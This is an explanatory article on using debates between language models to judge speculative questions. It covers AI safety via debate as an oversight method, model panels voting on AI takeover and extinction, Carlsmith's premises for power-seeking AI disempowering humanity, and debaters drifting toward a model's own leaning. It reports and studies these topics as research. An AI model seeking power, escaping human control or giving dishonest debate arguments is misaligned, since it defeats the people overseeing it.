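# Simulated debates between language models on speculative questions, and how far to trust their conclusions

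## What a simulated debate is and what it could show

In a simulated debate, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write every part of an argument. Each part is called a debater, and the debaters together are the panel. Researchers have run such debates on school mathematics and exam questions. Other people run them on questions about the far future or ethics, where nobody can yet check the answer, and treat the outcome as evidence.

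One place to do this is Opper's *AI Roundtable*, a free website where users have asked panels of models more than 30,000 questions. Opper's *Will AI result in utopia or dystopia?* records a session with six models from six developers. When each model first answered alone, four chose dystopia, while Perplexity's Sonar Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose utopia. Each model then received the others' answers and could change its vote. Sonar Pro and Gemini both switched to dystopia, and both credited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for the point that utopia needs nearly everything to go right, while a few failures are enough for dystopia. The site reported a unanimous result.

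Even when a vote is six to none, its strength as evidence depends on how the votes came about. Judging that requires some knowledge of how language models produce text.

### How language models produce a debate

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as a process that adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. After training ends, conversations with the model don't change its weights.

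The prompt varies from one use to the next. It consists of the instructions, the question, and any documents or earlier messages. All of this has to fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can draw on at one time, which Anthropic's *Glossary* compares to a working memory. The model then writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a fragment of text a few characters long. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) pictures the possible continuations as a branching tree, with each reply as one path through it.

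Two runs with the same model and prompt can differ, sometimes in their conclusions. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put one trivial question to each model ten times, asking whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro, two members of the utopia panel, were right five and four times.

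In a debate, software pastes each model's reply into the prompts of the others, and the models need no other connection. When the site marks Sonar Pro as having "changed mind", the same fixed network has produced a different vote from a longer prompt. A new session with Sonar Pro would start without any trace of the discussion. Because each reply feeds into later prompts, a chance difference early on can change the rest of the debate, so a single transcript shows only one of many debates that could have happened.

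### Three uses of debate

People have built debates between language models for three purposes. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes two of them, debate for generating answers and debate for oversight. In the third, models speak for particular people or schools of thought to show how an argument might go.

In debate for answer generation, models exchange answers in order to reach a better one. The best-known early version comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They put a question separately to several copies of one model, pasted each copy's answer into the prompts of the others with a request for an updated answer, and repeated the step. Most of their runs used three copies of a 2023 ChatGPT model and two rounds, a round being one pass in which every debater speaks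 or answers once. In one example, a school problem about a chest of gems, the first copy answered 225 and the second answered 595, which is correct. After reading the second copy's working, the first changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. The reasoning behind the method, similar to that for consulting several sources, is that details separate attempts agree on are more likely to be true, and details they disagree on deserve another look.

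Du and colleagues tested debate on arithmetic, school mathematics, exam questions, biographies of computer scientists and two chess tasks, and it beat a single model on all six. Every task had something to mark the answers against, in some cases a chess engine or a set of facts from Wikipedia. The copies of the model typically ended up agreeing whether or not they had found the right answer, and they affirmed wrong answers with confidence. Without something to mark against, the researchers could not have told from the agreement alone whether an answer was right.

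The method has since come into everyday use. VentureBeat described a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which four models answer a query and assess one another's answers with the names removed, and then a "chairman" model writes the final reply. AI Roundtable has models from different developers follow much the same procedure as Du and colleagues, on questions that often have no answer key.

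Debate for oversight is older and addresses a different problem, which is how a person can supervise a system whose answers they can't check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had forgotten about passports would learn of the problem from Alice and the solution from Bob, because each agent gains by making their point.

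The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, telling the truth is the winning strategy for both agents. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Let H be a judge, meaning a fast procedure that looks at a question q and some statements and returns true or false. A judge working alone can settle questions of the form H(q). With one adviser, it can settle ∃x H(q, x), "there is an answer x that passes the check". With an opponent added, it can settle ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), "there is an answer x that passes the check whatever objection y anyone raises". If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question (at a polynomial rate), the game can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and any amount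 of time. So in theory a weak judge can decide questions far harder than it could settle alone. The result assumes perfect play and a judge who reliably gets the last small step right.

That last step is the problem for speculative questions. Irving and colleagues noted that agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. In their own experiment, two agents saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to a weak image classifier. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time after six pixels, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. A debate about whether AI will escape human control can reveal facts about present systems, some of them relevant, but it cannot reveal whether AI will escape.

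When people have chatbots debate, they tend to leave out two other features of the 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way to train agents over many contests until dishonesty no longer helped them win. Asking two existing chatbots to take sides copies the format without the training. They also wanted judges to reward an agent that admitted a question was too hard and argued successfully for that view. In the utopia session, by contrast, GPT-5.4 defended dystopia as the likelier outcome "in a forced binary".

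Language models were too weak in 2018 to debate in words. By 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported that debate helped weaker judges reach the right answer, for instance on comprehension questions about a science fiction story. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, objected that these tests had answers that were clearly right or wrong. The six tasks used by Du and colleagues did too. Irving and colleagues themselves thought it easy to be sceptical about debate on complex moral questions, where a judge might not abandon a mistaken first sentiment.

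A simulated debate can also serve as rehearsal for a real one, with no promise of a correct answer. In February 2026 the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, scheduled a debate on whether AI should make decisions about human life. *Simulating a Cambridge Union Debate With Multi-Agent LLMs* describes how t1mchee, who was due to speak, built a simulated debater for each of the six speakers from papers, interviews and speech plans. The plan was to run the debate dozens of times and see which arguments dominated, where the sides clashed and whether the result was stable. t1mchee also argues that the project is feasible because debate has improved accuracy when used for answer generation and oversight. This is weak evidence here, because a method can improve answers to mathematics problems and still misrepresent what a particular philosopher would say.

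Some direct evidence suggests that such stand-ins do not represent people faithfully. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), a study from two South Korean universities, compared personas based on census data with national surveys and found that the personas' opinions varied too little. The researchers then modeled debaters on real participants in a 2017 Korean exercise in public deliberation. The debaters reproduced neither the participants' starting opinions nor the way those opinions shifted. The study suggests using such debates to surface arguments and perspectives, not to simulate a real public. This more limited use is still helpful to somebody preparing to speak.

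Machines were making speeches on set motions before chatbots became common. IBM's Project Debater argued against human opponents in 2019. *Will AI ever be ethical?* (Connock and Stephen, 2021) describes how, in late 2021, Nvidia's Megatron model produced a speech for the Oxford Union in favour of the motion that AI will never be ethical, and then another against it. On 1 April 2023 the discussion forum LessWrong published a joke debate between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude+ on the merits of AI safety via debate. The moderator, Ruby (2023), in *[New LW Feature] “Debates”*, had assigned Claude+ the optimistic side, but by its third turn Claude+ was calling GPT-4's arguments "very persuasive". This collapse of the assigned disagreement was serious even though the event was a joke, and Ruby remarked that the quick convergence looked suspicious.

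### Kinds of speculative question

A speculative question has no answer to check against when it is asked, because it concerns the far future, an untested possibility or a disputed value. Some are forecasts whose outcomes will become known. For example, "Will an AI system run a profitable company without human help before 2029?" will have an answer in a few years, barring disputes over the wording. Anyone who runs debates on a hundred such questions can later count how many verdicts were right.

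Other forecasts may never resolve. Opper's *Is AI going to take over the world?* ended with the same six models voting "No" unanimously. The question sets no date, so events could prove that answer wrong but never conclusively confirm it. Grok 4.1 Fast argued there that safeguards and international cooperation had kept earlier feared technologies in check and would do the same for AI. In the utopia session, it argued that AI, unlike past technology, could escape human control. These replies are hard to reconcile, and when a forecast has no deadline, such contradictions are among the few signs of error a reader will get.

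The remaining kind of question concerns values or concepts, such as whether a machine could be ethical or whether one should have authority over human lives. Complete knowledge of the future would not settle these. Questions that look like forecasts can also depend on values or concepts. Opper's *What kind of future will AI result in?* gave the six models five options, from extreme utopia to extreme dystopia. After two rounds, three voted for neutral and three for mild dystopia. Both groups expected much the same world, with large gains in medicine and science alongside surveillance and concentrated power. Much of their disagreement was over whether such a world should be called a dystopia, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its vote on exactly that point.

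### Arguments, verdicts and agreement

A debate produces three things that a reader might use: a list of arguments, a verdict (the answer or winner the debate ends with), and some measure of how far the debaters agreed. One can change without the others, but they are easy to mistake for a single result when they appear on one page, as they do in AI Roundtable. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a panel of model personas that debates ethical policy choices. Swapping two personas changed the arguments and the alliances even where the panel's final choice stayed the same.

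Readers can check each argument's facts and logic without knowing the right answer to the debate question, and an argument is no better for having six endorsements instead of one. For example, the argument that persuaded Sonar Pro and Gemini reveals little about AI if "utopia" means near-perfection and "dystopia" means any serious and lasting failure, because dystopia is then easier to reach by definition. Tests are still needed to find out whether the debate missed important arguments that specialists know of, and whether ten more runs would produce new ones. A lopsided verdict can also shorten the list of arguments. After the unanimous vote, the site's "strongest arguments" contained only one entry, for dystopia, but after the three-to-three split they included a case for mild utopia, which had received no votes.

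A verdict is harder to test. It has to be compared with the truth or, if that isn't possible, judged by how well debates have done on similar questions whose answers are now known. It should also be more accurate than answers obtained from the same models with less computation. All of this can be checked for forecasts that resolve. If a forecast may never resolve, the only track record comes from other questions, and success at school mathematics is weak evidence that a debate can predict the next century. On a question of value, a verdict may mean only that one side argued better by some stated standard.

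Agreement is probably the easiest of the three to misread. In the utopia session, the four-to-two vote for dystopia before the exchange is more informative than the final vote, because the two models that later joined the majority had just read four answers in its favour. A change of vote also doesn't prove that an argument caused it. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, debaters changed position in similar ways when they could not see one another's contributions, and moved much less when they simply restated their starting positions. On 50 opinion questions, Qian found that models ended with the option they had first chosen in more than 90% of comparisons, even where their replies expressed plenty of disagreement. A usable measure of agreement therefore needs the votes from before and after the exchange, and a control run in which the same models reconsider without seeing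 each other's answers.

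## Choosing and wording the question

A control run cannot correct for a badly worded question, because every run uses the same wording. AI Roundtable is useful for seeing how much wording matters, because its users have put many versions of a few questions about AI to panels that share some of the same models. The site's records are evidence of how models answered particular wordings, not of what AI will do.

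### Can, may, will and likely

Wunderlich's *About the AI Roundtable* describes the site's two original formats. In a poll, each model picks an option once, on its own. In a debate, a second round follows only if the first votes differ. Opper reports that six models agreed on "No" after discussing the question "Is AI going to take over the world?", but they almost certainly didn't discuss it, and none of the six replies mentions another model.

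The panel consisted of Sonar Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a poll, the same six models answered Opper's *Can AI destroy the world due to humanity loosing control of it?*, and all six voted Yes. The procedure was effectively the same, but the second question used "can" instead of "will", asked about destruction instead of takeover, and supplied a cause. Claude wrote that this second question was about possibility, so even "a non-trivial chance" made Yes the right answer. It also argued differently, describing a superintelligent system that acquires resources in ways incompatible with human survival, whereas on the takeover question it saw no credible pathway from today's AI to a system that seeks domination.

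Another pair of debates differs in fewer ways. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 all voted Yes in Opper's *Do you think AI may end humanity?* and No in Opper's *Is it likely that AI will end humanity?* Claude first voted No on the "may" question, then switched when the others pointed out that "may" only requires a possibility. On the second question, Claude and Gemini both took "likely" to mean a probability above 50%.

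These votes are consistent, because anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should answer Yes to "may" and No to "likely". 10% won five of the six votes in Opper's *Chance AI ends humanity*, where the options were 0, 3, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 99%. The same opinion can therefore produce a unanimous Yes, a unanimous No or a number, and only the number shows what the opinion was. The number also depends on the options offered. Most of the models cited surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%, but 5% was not an option.

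Small differences between records may have nothing to do with wording. Two polls of six models each were both titled *Is AI a threat to humanity?*, and one returned four Yes votes while the other returned five.

### Questions that assume the event

Opper's *What is the most lickley scinereo of the human race becoming second to artificial intelligence* (the spelling is the user's) produced one of the site's most alarming results. All six models described a gradual handover through dependence and competition. Kimi K2.5 wrote of AI systems assuming "irreversible control of civilization's critical functions". This looks like a reversal of the unanimous No on takeover.

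Most of the difference comes from the question. The user took it for granted that humans would become second and asked how. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out that its answer assumed this would happen, and that the overall probability was contested. The page's headline, that humanity "will gradually drift into secondary status", left out this condition.

The two sessions also differed in their models and format. The later one used a newer version of Claude and replaced Grok with DeepSeek V3.2. It was an open debate, in which models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and each model read the others' answers before giving its final one. Neither record is dated. The site's developer, felix089 (2026), announced the site in *Show HN* on 24 March 2026 and added open questions shortly afterwards.

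The meaning of "take over" also matters. If a takeover requires a wish to rule, a slow loss of human control doesn't count as one. GPT-5.4 voted No on takeover while expecting AI to become deeply embedded in governments and armies, which is close to the gradual handover that the other panel described. In Opper's *Will AI take over the world?*, 31 of the 33 models polled voted No, many on the ground that AI has no desires or intentions of its own.

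"How soon" questions make a similar assumption. The six models from the takeover session also answered Opper's question *How soon are we going to experience a doomsday scenario*, which was about a rogue superintelligent AI. Four chose "more than 10 years" and two chose "never". Kimi K2.5 chose "more than 10 years" but wrote that the scenario might never happen. There was no option for "probably never, but I can't rule it out", so its vote was recorded as a forecast that the scenario would happen.

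Surveys of people have the same problem. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers after reading the questions. For some of them, respondents had to assume that a machine able to outperform humans at every task would eventually be built.

### What the options leave out

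In Opper's *What is the most likely long-term outcome of artificial general intelligence?*, the same six models split evenly among three outcomes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Two chose AGI replacing humanity, two chose it serving humanity, and two chose it keeping humans much as people keep pets. None chose "AGI will not be achieved". The site nevertheless called replacement the majority answer in its headline, though it received only two of the six votes.

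The split disappeared in Opper's *What is the probability that AGI will become the successor of the human race*, where all six models chose the option "It's impossible to make a reasonable prediction". The question was also badly built because, as GPT-5.4 complained, the user asked for a probability but offered no numbers. When the list contained only percentages, five of these six models chose 10%. They could therefore give an estimate despite having voted for "impossible", but they may not have thought it well founded.

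A vague middle option can have a similar effect. Opper's *What will be the most likely result of AI development* offered a utopian future, a catastrophe, no AGI, and a "neutral/ambiguous future". All six votes went to the last option, which almost any mixed outcome would fit. By contrast, Opper's *with the continued improvements in ai, what is a more likely future* offered only three films as possible futures, and the panel unanimously chose *Elysium*, which is about a society divided by class. Because the panel could only choose among those three, its vote is little evidence that any of them is likely.

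### Measured effects of order and format

Controlled experiments are better evidence on option order, because users of the site change several things at once. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested Phi-3-mini, a small model, on survey questions and found that reversing the answer scale moved the average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn mild disagreement into mild agreement. The study then used the original order for half of its samples and the reversed order for the other half.

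The effect is sometimes smaller. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes in language models, also reversed the response options, and the average score across models moved by only 0.03. Scores under the two orders correlated at 0.93 when models picked from a list and at 0.73 when they answered in their own words.

An average like that can hide one badly affected model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order had a detectable effect in 20 of 90 comparisons, mostly involving GPT-5 mini. When this model restated its position freely, it favoured the first option by up to 15.8 percentage points. It favoured the last option by up to 23.3 points in yes/no answers and up to 12.9 in forced choices. Since the direction depended on the format, no single correction would have worked for all three. It is more practical to run both orders with the models that will debate.

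### Writing a better question

The takeover question needs a definition, a date and a threshold. One possible version is:

> By the end of 2050, will AI systems control most of the world's electricity supply or armed forces, with the governments responsible having tried and failed for at least a year to regain control?

This definition covers both a sudden seizure and a slow handover, and it doesn't depend on whether AI has desires. It leaves out a dictator who uses obedient AI to seize power, which needs a separate question. Others may prefer a different threshold, but a wider definition will usually raise the estimate. For example, four models settled near 20% in Opper's *Should we be worried about artificial superintelligence becoming a dominant "species"*, where oppressing humans "in some way" was enough.

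The options could be bands of probability: below 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 20%, 20 to 50%, and above 50%. These cover the full range, and the models don't have to guess whether "yes" means possible or probable. The list should also include "cannot be determined". *Think Again!* (2025), a study of models' opinions, gave its models an option for refusing to answer. Because every model can end up choosing such an option, it is worth running the question both with and without it and publishing both results. It is best not to demand certainty. The site's developer remarked in *Show HN* that "100% certain" framings push most models to "maybe" or "no".

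The next step is to write at least two paraphrases that the same facts would settle in the same way. Replacing "will" with "could" changes which facts would settle the question. If a model writes the paraphrases, it needs to see the answer options. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol received an incomplete survey question without its options, misread it, and produced five versions that the original options could not answer. The researchers then included the options in the request and used a separate prompt to check that the options still made sense as answers.

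If a question has to stay yes/no, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a useful template. It puts each question in five forms, among them a neutral choice between two options, a plain yes/no question, a request to agree, and a request to disagree, where "no" implies agreement. A model with a stable view should say yes to some forms and no to others, so one that says no to all of them is responding to the wording rather than the content.

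Before any debate, each paraphrase then goes to the panel in fresh sessions, with the options in both orders. If the answers fall in different bands, that spread belongs in the result, and picking the wording that gives the clearest verdict would hide it.

### Splitting a conclusion into premises

Even a well-worded question can contain several disagreements. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a good example of how to separate them. His report argues that by 2070 people may lose control of AI systems that seek power, and that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives

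0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with strong records on questions that have resolved. Carlsmith published their May 2023 figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The last column of the table is a judgement about which premises someone could link to forecasts that will resolve.

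| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Could forecasts test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 80% | Largely, with dated tests of ability |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | Partly, through spending and sales |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | Partly, through safety tests |
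| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | Yes, if people can agree on the cause |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | No, since nobody could confirm "permanently" |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | No, this is mostly a question of value |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%. A debate between "5%" and "1%" would not show where the two sides disagree. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, with a combined probability of 42% against his 21%, but far less worried about the last three, with 0.5% against his 25%. Premise 5 contributes most to the difference between the two products, because Carlsmith's 40% is eight times the superforecasters' 5%. A debate on that premise should focus on whether a trillion-dollar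 disaster would lead people to regain control. The gap on premise 6 is wider in percentage points, but Carlsmith thought that premise largely philosophical and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

The unanimous No on takeover could hide the same kind of disagreement. Kimi K2.5 argued that AI lacks persistent goals, which bears on premise 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro argued that people could cut the power, which bears mainly on premise 5. GPT-5.4 raised the risk of humans using AI to centralise power, which falls outside Carlsmith's argument. In a debate on the conclusion, all three count as support for No, and nobody has to test whether any one of them is strong enough.

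The prompt for a debate on a single premise has to state what to assume. For premise 5, it might read: "Assume that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways have already caused more than $1 trillion of damage. Will this go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently by 2070?" Without that instruction, debaters can go back to arguing that such systems will never exist. The assumption also has to be reported with the verdict, because a verdict of 40% here applies only to a situation that Carlsmith thought had a 13.5% chance of arising.

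### Does multiplication make the total too low?

Critics call one version of this worry the multiple-stage fallacy. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to 35%, even if the person who assigned those numbers would have called the conclusion probable. Multiplying also leaves out cases where the conclusion is true but a premise is false. Carlsmith accepts this last point, calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for it.

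He replies to the rest that a direct estimate has its own bias, because it can hide how many things must happen together. He also reworked the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was trying to keep his answers consistent and admits that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

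The superforecasters' figures give the objection some support. Their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. Part of that gap could come from the way the figures are combined, since the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. Someone running debates can check for the same gap by asking for the probability of the conclusion in one set of sessions and the probability of each premise in another. A large difference would mean that at least one estimate is unreliable.

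Carlsmith was unsure of his own total. Using low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, a range that a debater given only the headline figure won't see. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought the original 5% was "much too low".

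Forecasts with nearer dates could narrow some of this disagreement. For premise 4, a panel could estimate whether AI systems acting outside their instructions will cause $1 billion of damage in a single incident before 2030, and a named public body would decide the cause. Readers could see within a few years if the panel was wrong. No comparable near-term question exists for premise 5, where Carlsmith's figure was eight times the superforecasters'.

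## Choosing the debaters: one model in several roles, copies of one model, or different models

Once the question is ready, the next step is to choose which models will argue it. In a debate on Carlsmith's premise 5, about whether AI systems that have already caused a trillion-dollar disaster would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, one model could write both sides or several models could share the work. The prompts could assign positions or let the debaters state their own. There are four common arrangements.

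| Arrangement | How to build it | Calls for three debaters and two rounds | Where disagreement can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one text | Ask for a complete dialogue between three speakers | 1 | Objections that the model includes in its own reply |
| One model, separate roles | Call the model once per speaker per round, with a different position in each prompt | 6 | The assigned positions |
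| Copies without roles | Make the same calls with the same prompt | 6 | Chance differences between runs |
| Different developers' models | Send the same calls to different models | 6 | Differences in training, plus chance |

In a same-model panel, all the debaters run on one model, while a mixed panel uses models from different developers. Debaters in either kind of panel can be assigned roles.

### What each arrangement costs

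Most of the extra computation from adding debaters goes to reading. Before each new round, every debater reads the others' latest replies, so n debaters read n(n − 1) replies in total, or 6 for three debaters and 30 for six. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out that reading and reasoning share a limited number of tokens, so each added debater leaves fewer for reasoning.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, measured how many tokens and how much time debates used with 23 small models whose weights anyone can download. Three debaters over three rounds wrote about as much text as nine independent runs of the same model, but the debates processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

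Long debates can also overflow the context window. In some seven-debater runs with the model Qwen3.5-27B, 93 to 100% of the final replies were empty because the transcript had left no room for an answer, and the scoring software counted them as wrong. Across the study, debate at first appeared 1.84 percentage points worse than independent voting, but rerunning the affected debates with a larger window removed almost all of that gap. Empty or truncated replies in the last round are therefore a reason to discard a verdict.

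Generating more text doesn't reliably improve answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a single Qwen model told to work carefully and check its work scored 66.7% on hard exam questions, using 619 tokens. A debate between copies of the model scored 60.7%, using 17,401 tokens. The prompts differed, so the debate format may not explain the whole gap. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which paired different models, found that using more than two debaters took much more computation but gave similar accuracy.

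### One model arguing with itself

The single-text arrangement needs the least computation, and it can produce real objections. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, already do something similar without being asked. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the working of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with text from ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to label the texts. DeepSeek-R1's working was 35 percentage points more likely than that of its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to pose a question and answer it, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective, after the researchers allowed for length. In one sentence-rewriting task, Gemini identified seven perspectives, including one that suggested alternative wordings and one that objected when those wordings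 changed the meaning.

Those labels are imperfect. On transcripts of human debates with the names removed, Gemini matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. But the study also included an experiment that didn't depend on counting voices. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, strengthening an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" raised accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model's written reasoning also contained more self-questioning and checking.

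This is good evidence that arguing with itself can help a model solve problems with checkable answers. It doesn't show that the voices are independent, since they come from the same weights and each continues the text that the earlier ones began. A model that writes both sides in one reply can also raise only objections it can already answer. Telling a reasoning model to stage a dialogue may add little, because it has probably considered some of the same objections before replying.

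### Assigning positions

With separate calls, a researcher can hold each debater to a position. *SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) describes a system in which two models take opposite sides and the prompt sets a level of "contentiousness". The level starts at 0.9, and the software divides it by 1.2 after each round. The debate ends when the level reaches about 0.1 or the arguments stop improving. How strongly a debater opposes something can depend entirely on this number. On gene editing, GPT-4 wrote of "unacceptable risks" at 0.9, gave both sides equal weight at 0.5, and was wholly supportive at 0.

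In one of Chang's tests, two GPT-4 debaters argued over whether to regulate language models in academic research. When the contentiousness level was lowered to 0.3, the debater in favour of regulation accepted several of its opponent's points, but the prompt had asked for conciliation, so that agreement is not evidence about regulation. Three OpenAI models each scored the main debate in two orders, and the side for regulation won five times and tied once. The debaters and judges all came from OpenAI, so a shared leaning towards regulation may explain the result.

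Models without assigned positions may simply agree, which leaves nothing to judge. In *Manufacturing debate* (2024), Richard Coyne gave ChatGPT and Claude the same warning about AI systems that talk to one another, then pasted messages between them. The two models agreed on everything and added further facts. Coyne then told ChatGPT to defend such conversations and Claude to oppose them, and they mostly restated their positions. Claude demanded a total ban, with stage directions such as "slams fist on table", while ChatGPT gradually conceded that a precautionary approach might be necessary. Neither looked for contradictions in the other's case. This was a single exchange, and Coyne had asked ChatGPT for replies of only 50 words, which left little space for rebuttal.

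ChatGPT's concessions resemble a pattern that Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues measured in 2023 models in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024). They generated background stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic debaters, who discussed gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third debater received only the instruction "You are an American", and the researchers used its answers to measure the model's own leaning. Every debater regularly rated the seriousness of the issue from 0 to 10, and the software kept these ratings out of the transcript.

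Over 40 repetitions, the partisans drifted towards the third debater's view, even when that debater was absent. Simulated Republicans who talked only to other Republicans became more moderate, whereas like-minded people usually become more extreme when they talk to each other. To test the cause, the researchers retrained one model on 2,000 answers written from a partisan standpoint. The debaters kept their original stories, but their ratings followed the model's new leaning.

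The size of these effects is out of date, because today's models are much more capable. The unfaithful personas in the Korean study of simulated citizens suggest that role-play is still unreliable, although that study did not test for drift towards a model's own leaning. The safest course is to repeat the 2024 check on the models in use, by asking each debater for a private rating before and after every round and asking the same model for a rating without a role. If the debaters all move towards the rating given without a role, the shift is weak evidence that the arguments were good.

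It also makes more sense to assign a debater a position than a personality. For premise 5, this means telling it to defend the claim that governments would regain control, rather than telling it to be a sceptic. Ferreira and colleagues gave small models personas with unusual reasoning styles, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. Compared with debates without personas, three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three sets of questions, and three very different ones lowered it by about 1 to 4 points. More capable models lost less accuracy, so the largest models may lose none.

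### How many independent voices a panel contains

Suppose five debaters agree that premise 5 is unlikely. The more often they make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of fully independent opinions that the panel is equivalent to.

To derive it, let each of n debaters give an estimate whose error has variance σ², and let the errors of any two debaters have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

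Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of m independent debaters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

| Correlation of errors, ρ | Three debaters | Five debaters | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | none |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

The last column is 1/ρ, an upper limit that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives for panels of model judges. At a correlation of 0.6, going from three debaters to five adds the equivalent of about a tenth of an independent debater, and a thousand debaters would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

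The formula also works for right-or-wrong answers, where ρ is the correlation between two debaters' errors across questions. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it to approximate the accuracy of a majority vote. If five debaters are each right 70% of the time, the approximation gives about 84% when their errors are independent. When ρ is 0.6, it gives about 70%, which is no better than one debater. The approximation is rough for so few debaters, but the drop in accuracy is too large to be explained by that.

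The formula assumes that all debaters are about equally accurate and that all pairs are about equally correlated. It also requires questions with known answers, because debaters can agree on a wrong answer as well as a right one. For a speculative question, ρ has to be estimated from similar questions that have already resolved, and it may not be the same for questions about the distant future.

### Errors shared across developers

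Many people choose models from different companies in the hope of a low ρ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. One of their datasets came from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The average over all pairs of models was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have given 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

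The 60% figure is how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. It is not the share of all questions on which they make the same error, and it is not the ρ in the formula. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 questions and their misses are independent. They will both miss about ten. If they choose the same wrong option on six of those ten, the figure is 60%, even though the correlation between their records of right and wrong answers is zero. A later paper reported that models "agree on wrong answers 60% of the time", which leaves out the condition that both are wrong.

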